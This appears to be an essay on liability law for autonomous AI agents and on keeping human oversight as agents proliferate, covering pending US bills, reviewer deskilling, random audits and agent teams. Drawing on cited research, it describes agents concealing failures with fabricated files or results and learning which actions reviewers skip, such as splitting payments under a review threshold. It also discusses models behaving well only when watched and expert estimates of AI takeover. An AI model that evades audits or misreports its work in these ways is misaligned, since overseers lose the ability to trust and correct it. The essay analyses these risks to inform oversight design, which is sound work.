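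On this view, a model could do most of the work on a paper and still not qualify as an author. A person named on the paper must answer for work they may not have done, much as LLVM's policy treats the contributor as the author of AI-generated code. The rule gives readers somebody to write to when they find an error. The names are a less reliable guide to who had the ideas, so the committee also requires authors to disclose how they used AI.

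### The bills before Congress

US federal law doesn't yet specify who is liable when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Legal experts told Bloomberg that existing law may not be enough. For example, the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person wanted the agent to hack anything. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

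Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are the House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would introduce civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

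On that description, Shambaugh would have had a claim against the company whose model wrote the attack on him, without having to show that anyone intended it. He would first have had to find out which company that was, and the operator had switched between models from several. The company would also have had a strong interest in proving that the operator ordered the attack, because the attack would then not have been an unintended action of the model. The lawsuit would have centered on whether the operator did order it, which Shambaugh considered 20% likely.

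Other proposals differ over who should pay and whether careful behaviour should protect them.

- **The CLAIM Act**, a discussion draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue.
- **The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy** deals with hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill also covers the people who operate agents and includes criminal liability.
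- **The AI LEAD Act**, proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems much like other products. Deployers could be liable if they misused or modified a system but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
- **The Trump America AI Act**, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

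The word "foreseeable" in the last proposal would leave room for the same defence that survives under AB 316. The CLAIM Act would leave much less room, since a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. But the developer may have had little to do with the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator chose the blog, the timers and the instruction not to ask, and a law that makes only the developer pay gives such an operator little reason to choose differently. The Hawley-Murphy bill covers both developers and operators, but only for hacking.

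The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a model bill with a narrower form of strict liability. This liability would apply only to developers of the most advanced models and only to catastrophic harm, and a developer could never argue in its defence that its model "acted on its own". The institute's companion bill on product liability would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, and would void contracts that move an advanced developer's liability to another business. Without such a rule, a large developer could use its terms of service to avoid much of the risk.

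None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Careless, overloaded and absent reviewers

Suppose a European hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in scans, and a radiologist is supposed to confirm each result. The system misses a tumour, and the delay costs the patient €200,000 in care and lost income. Assume the system is defective and that the AI Act's duties and the new product rules both apply.

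| The radiologist | Oversight duties alone | Negligence claim against the hospital | Product liability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: had ten minutes and barely looked | The hospital may have complied, and the patient bears the loss | The hospital pays for its employee's mistake | The manufacturer pays |
| Overloaded: had 20 seconds per scan | A regulator can fine the hospital, but the patient still bears the loss | The hospital pays if the patient proves that the workload was unreasonable | The manufacturer pays |
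| Absent: nobody looked | A regulator can fine the hospital, but the patient still bears the loss | The hospital pays if a reasonable hospital would have had someone look | The manufacturer pays |

The AI Act gives an injured person a right to complain to an authority but no right to damages, and any fine goes to the state. They can still use a breach of the Act as evidence in a lawsuit on other grounds.

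The negligence claims may fail because in many courts the patient must show that a proper review would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If careful radiologists would have caught this kind of tumour 40% of the time, she fails that test, even if the hospital had nobody looking. The worse people are at finding a system's errors, the easier it is for a hospital to argue that skipping the review made no difference. Some courts would compensate her for the lost chance, here 40% of €200,000, or €80,000. English courts have refused to do so in medical cases.

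The manufacturer's position is the same in all three rows because the directive does not let it pay the patient less when someone else also failed. It can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law. It might also argue that the system was safe when used as instructed, with a careful radiologist checking every scan. That argument should fail if hospitals predictably rush the check, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.

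The radiologist rarely pays damages, because her employer is liable for her mistakes. She may still lose her job or face her professional regulator, even when the hospital set the pace that overloaded her. Holding the organisation liable protects patients' compensation, but it does not stop her from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over.

Making the company pay also changes how much checking it does. A company that bears the whole loss from an error has reason to keep reviewing at lower error rates than one that bears only part of the loss. But once errors are rare enough, even a company that bears the whole loss would save money by dropping the human reviewer. Strict liability would allow that, but Article 14 would still require a way for people to oversee a high-risk system.

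All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. A patient can collect from a hospital or a large manufacturer, but a court order against an anonymous hobbyist may be worth nothing. For cars, the usual solution is compulsory insurance, and Doctronic's malpractice policy is an early example of insurance for AI. Before setting a price, an insurer would want to know how often the system errs and who checks it, which could give the company a financial reason to keep track of both.

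## Can human oversight be kept as AI systems become more autonomous?

A company that promises an insurer or a regulator that people will check its AI system may find that promise harder to keep each year. The system will probably produce more work to check, and competitors may check less. Reviewers may understand less of what they read, and they can lose the skills that qualified them for the job.

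### Pressure on reviewers

Agents opened roughly six times as many pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 as in March, and no profession can train reviewers that quickly. Reviewers also have less attention for each request when they get more of them. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after handling 50 requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the person supervising an agent is usually also the person using it. That person has to get a job done while keeping track of the agent's plan, judging each of its requests and thinking about what could go wrong. The full record, including the agent's reasoning, tool choices and messages to other agents, can grow faster than anyone can read it.

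Competition discourages careful checking, because a firm that reviews everything delivers later than a rival that doesn't. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that firms will release unchecked work when outsiders bear part of the loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar pressure on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Two months later he proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he committed Anthropic to only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls it an experiment and a first small step.

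Some work is also too difficult for its reviewers. Nobody seems to have carefully checked all the definitions in Axiom Math's formal proof, and specialists in theoretical physics were wrong on several problems that an AI system had solved. A supervisor can read the agent's written reasoning instead, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which that reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

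### Bainbridge's ironies

Loss of skill is a slower problem, and psychologists described it long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) discusses people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator typically has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

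Taking over from an automated system requires skill that fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a plant may be clumsy at running it by hand. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than usual. An operator responding to an alarm has to work out the plant's condition under pressure, whereas someone already running it by hand would have a rough idea of it. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to work out their aircraft's condition in this way when the autopilot disconnected.

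Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Another of her ironies applies closely to AI. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The team that studied fruit flies would have accepted the agent's answer because it looked acceptable, although the agent had measured only one fly.

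Bainbridge also noticed that the harm would be delayed, because the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the job by doing it manually. The next generation of operators would not have those skills. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or train on a simulator where that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

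### How much skill do people lose?

One of the clearest measurements comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. Doctors at these centres found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards.

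That is a relative fall of about a fifth within months, among experienced doctors. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the people examined without AI in the later period may have been healthier. The doctors may also have been busier then. The plausible range for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant finished the coding task only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write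 the code. This suggests that how people use AI matters as much as whether they use it, though one session and one quiz cannot show what happens over a career.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, because people who delegate a task will use their brains less while doing it even if they kept the skill.

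Employers may not notice that their workforce has lost a skill until they need it. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper describes call centres where AI agents handle the ordinary calls and pass the exceptions to people. Junior staff used to learn from the ordinary calls, so they are now less prepared for the exceptions.

Suppose a firm needs 20 senior reviewers, two leave each year, and a beginner takes six years to become one. If the firm stops hiring beginners in 2026, earlier recruits will replace the people who leave until the end of 2031. From 2032, nobody will replace them, and the number of reviewers will fall by two a year. If the firm resumes hiring beginners in 2032, it will have only eight reviewers left when the first of them qualifies in 2038. It could recruit experienced people from its competitors, unless they stopped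 training beginners too.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, a person must know the work, keep track of what the agent is doing and be in the habit of questioning it. People who use agents get less practice at all three. When an agent rarely needs correcting, its supervisor becomes a passive observer and is least prepared for the rare failure that matters.

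The paper also describes a potential feedback loop, which it does not measure. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. A tired supervisor will tend to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on those approvals rewards more such summaries. The next supervisor then has even less reason to look closely.

The concern about losing skills is strongest where people must still catch the machine's mistakes. Most people have lost some skill at long division since calculators arrived, but this does little harm because calculators are almost never wrong. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people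 can't learn to supervise agents well.

Some of their proposed remedies resemble Bainbridge's, such as regular work without AI, and others address bias. A reviewer could record a judgment before seeing the agent's, a step that may have helped the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from approving the work, which is hard to ensure when the reviewer is the agent's user, who nearly always wants the job finished.

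Planting known errors may be the most useful remedy, because it measures whether the others work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If a company plants 50 errors in an agent's work and reviewers find 30, they are catching about 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 72%. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the reviewers are getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start looking for the kinds of error the company plants.

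### Four views of control

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They think people can stay in control because inventing a technology is different from putting it to use. A laboratory may train a model in months, but a hospital or bank needs much longer to integrate it, and people decide at each stage how much the system may do. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

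Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a range of controls, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and do not want a person to approve every decision. They think that if a person had to, either they would approve decisions without really checking them or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor.

The history of driverless cars gives their view some support. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis the year after one dragged a woman along a street. In both cases, poor control was bad for business. But software agents spread much faster than driverless cars, and their share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled in six months. The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research without waiting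 for any hospital or bank to adopt it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and two co-authors took a stricter position in the 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They ranked agents by how much control people hand over, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code, and argued that the risks to people grow at each level. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems.

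Their rule is hard to apply to coding agents, which constantly write and run new code. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on the limits around it, and MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated machine but still published a blog post. The 2026 paper also complicates the earlier one's case for semi-autonomous systems. If overseeing AI erodes people's skills, they may gradually become unable to use the control that such systems leave them. Semi-autonomous systems would then be safer only if employers paid to keep their supervisors skilled.

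Others would rely on tests and monitoring instead of having people read every output. A software company can release a change to 1% of its users and reverse it automatically if crashes increase. Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant told TechTarget that his firm lets agents decide more as it comes to trust them, and that some agents flag other agents' transactions for a person to review. This approach suits faults that show up quickly and are easy to undo. It does little about a hidden vulnerability that attackers will find a year later, and AI checkers can miss the same faults as the agents they check.

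Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that human checks will be enough for much longer. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. In *‘Sock puppets’*, Field (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

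Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gives a one-in-three chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If the two estimates cover roughly the same period, they imply about a 30% chance that AI systems this powerful would take over. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

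These are one expert's judgments and can't be checked against past cases, but they matter for the choice of safeguards. A system that could outwit its overseers might behave well whenever it was watched, so audits and approval buttons would give false reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that such a system could exist, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI system could gain power that nobody decided to give it. People can still cut off the money and computers that today's agents run on, but that would be a weaker safeguard against a system that could copy itself elsewhere.

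### Sorting work by what could go wrong

People can keep meaningful oversight of the agents that companies use now without reading everything, if they decide in advance what to check most closely. Useful criteria include how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Renaming files in a backed-up folder: let the agent work and audit a sample | Sending routine emails: approve the template and recipients, then audit a sample |
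| **A lot at stake** | Changing a popular website: release it to a few users first, with someone ready to reverse it | Deleting customer records or paying a large sum: a competent person checks before anything happens |

Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted by TechTarget, sorts decisions in a similar way. He says agents can route packages by fixed rules, but a person should look at unusual returns and must make the final decision where law or ethics requires it.

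Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week. Spending two minutes reviewing each one would take 333 hours. If 0.8% of the actions, or 80, are irreversible, as in Anthropic's February sample, a person could spend five minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of 300 others chosen at random. That would take less than 17 hours.

The sorting can go wrong, especially if the agent does it, because a harmless-sounding request such as "clean up old branches" can lead to deletions from a shared server. The company can also use its random sample to test the sorting, by having reviewers check whether each action was easy to undo.

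### What a random audit can find

If a share p of all outputs are wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the audit has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance that 300 checks include an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
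|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

An audit's accuracy depends much more on how many outputs are checked than on how many there are in total. A company with a million outputs needs roughly the same 300 checks as one with 20,000, which makes auditing attractive as volume grows. If a reviewer checks n outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 checks.

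This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60%, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.6%, and they need about 500 checks for the same 95% chance. If they can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, checking more work won't reveal it. The company therefore needs to know its reviewers' catch rate to interpret a clean audit, which is another reason to plant errors.

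Audits are good at estimating how often ordinary mistakes happen, but they give little protection against one rare disaster. Suppose one of an agent's 100,000 outputs would ruin the company. A random check of 300 outputs has a 0.3% chance of including it, and a check of 3,000 has a 3% chance. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read 95,000 of the outputs before the company released them. To guard against rare disasters, companies need to limit what an agent can do and review every action that could cause one.

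Selecting work for review at random has an advantage over fixed rules if agents learn what their overseers tend to ignore. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that agents could learn this, citing research in which agents hid failures by making up files or results. An agent that knew reviewers read only payments above $1,000 could split a larger payment in two. It could not avoid a random sample this way, though it could still gamble that the payment would not be selected.

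### Someone with the authority to stop

An audit does little good if nobody acts on it. Leiva says a company should name the person responsible for a decision and let that person stop the process without penalty. Otherwise, he says, "no one's going to push the red button". Yusuf, who watched the rent emails in the lettings example, had a stop button but too little time to use it. Even with enough time, someone who gets a bonus for speed might not use it.

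Naming one person also prevents everyone from assuming somebody else will act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help before the victim fell silent. Among those who thought four others could hear it too, 31% did.

AI agents can behave similarly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

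No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The budget covered only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured the choice by the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

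Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and much smaller for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. So an operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

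Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice the danger to patients and try to fix it. They tended to stay within their own part of the job even when they saw a problem. Controlling statistically for those three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's advantage. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the cause in the sepsis task, though it explained less of the gap in the news task.

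Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, reviews by other agents and telling every coder to take responsibility for safety. In the most reliable one, the manager wrote a document setting out what a safe system had to do and named one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. The document seemed to make agents more cautious, while the safety lead got them to test the program and fix the problems they found.

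The safety lead was itself an AI agent, and all five models came from Anthropic, so the experiment can't show that a human safety lead would have the same effect. Nobody in the experiment could be held accountable either, because the agent in charge of safety had nothing to lose. A company could copy the arrangement by giving a named employee a written standard and the power to change anything that falls short of it. That would at least avoid the situation where four people each handle part of an agent's work and none checks all of it.

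### AI that helps build AI

Oversight is hardest to keep when AI systems are used to build the next AI system. AI companies already use models to write code, filter data and make chips run more efficiently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei places these uses at one end of a spectrum called recursive self-improvement. At the other end, a model would build its successor without people intervening or understanding how, and the successor would do the same. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

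When AI systems help build their successors, a mistake could spread further than one in an ordinary program. If a model introduced a subtle flaw into its successor's training and reviewers missed it, the successor might help build a third model with the same flaw. Reviewers would face all the pressures that weaken oversight elsewhere, and they would have less and less time between models.

Amodei proposes that the law require leading laboratories to host outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, that this proposal is based on bank supervision. Amodei also wants risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, since a model can do harm before its public release. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Anthropic has already started to bring in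 outside evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and METR agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices.

An evaluator inside the company can see things that a customer or a court would learn much later, if at all, but may lack the authority to make the company act on them. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators whom a company invites in have even less power than those supervisors had. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

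Under Amodei's proposal, a much stronger model could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could substantially extend that wait. Anthropic's own wait lasts 14 days and still allows safety and security work with the new model. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

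Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait per generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations, the waits would delay that point by 84 days in total. He describes this figure as generous because it assumes that nobody makes any progress during the waits.

A rough calculation shows how generous. During the wait, the company can keep using its previous model. If the old model makes research run at a times its unaided speed, the new one makes it run at b times that speed, and the wait lasts w days, the real delay is

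w × (1 − a/b)

If the old model doubles the speed of development and the new one triples it, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than five days, and six such waits delay it by 28 days in total. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30 days. The delay is largest when a new model is far better than the last, which is also when evaluators most need the time. The main value of the wait may therefore be that evaluators can test a model before it starts work on its successor. How useful this is depends on whether they can finish in 14 days and whether anyone can extend the wait if they find problems.

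Critics also disagree about who should slow down first. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that developers should stay liable for harm. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its position at the front encourages others to race too.

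*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. He adds that such rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of the complaint about small models, but evaluators and delays would still cost a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders proportionally more.

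VandeHei and Allen also report that the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but no new law had followed by early December. Anthropic can therefore shorten its 14-day wait, and no law requires its competitors to adopt one.
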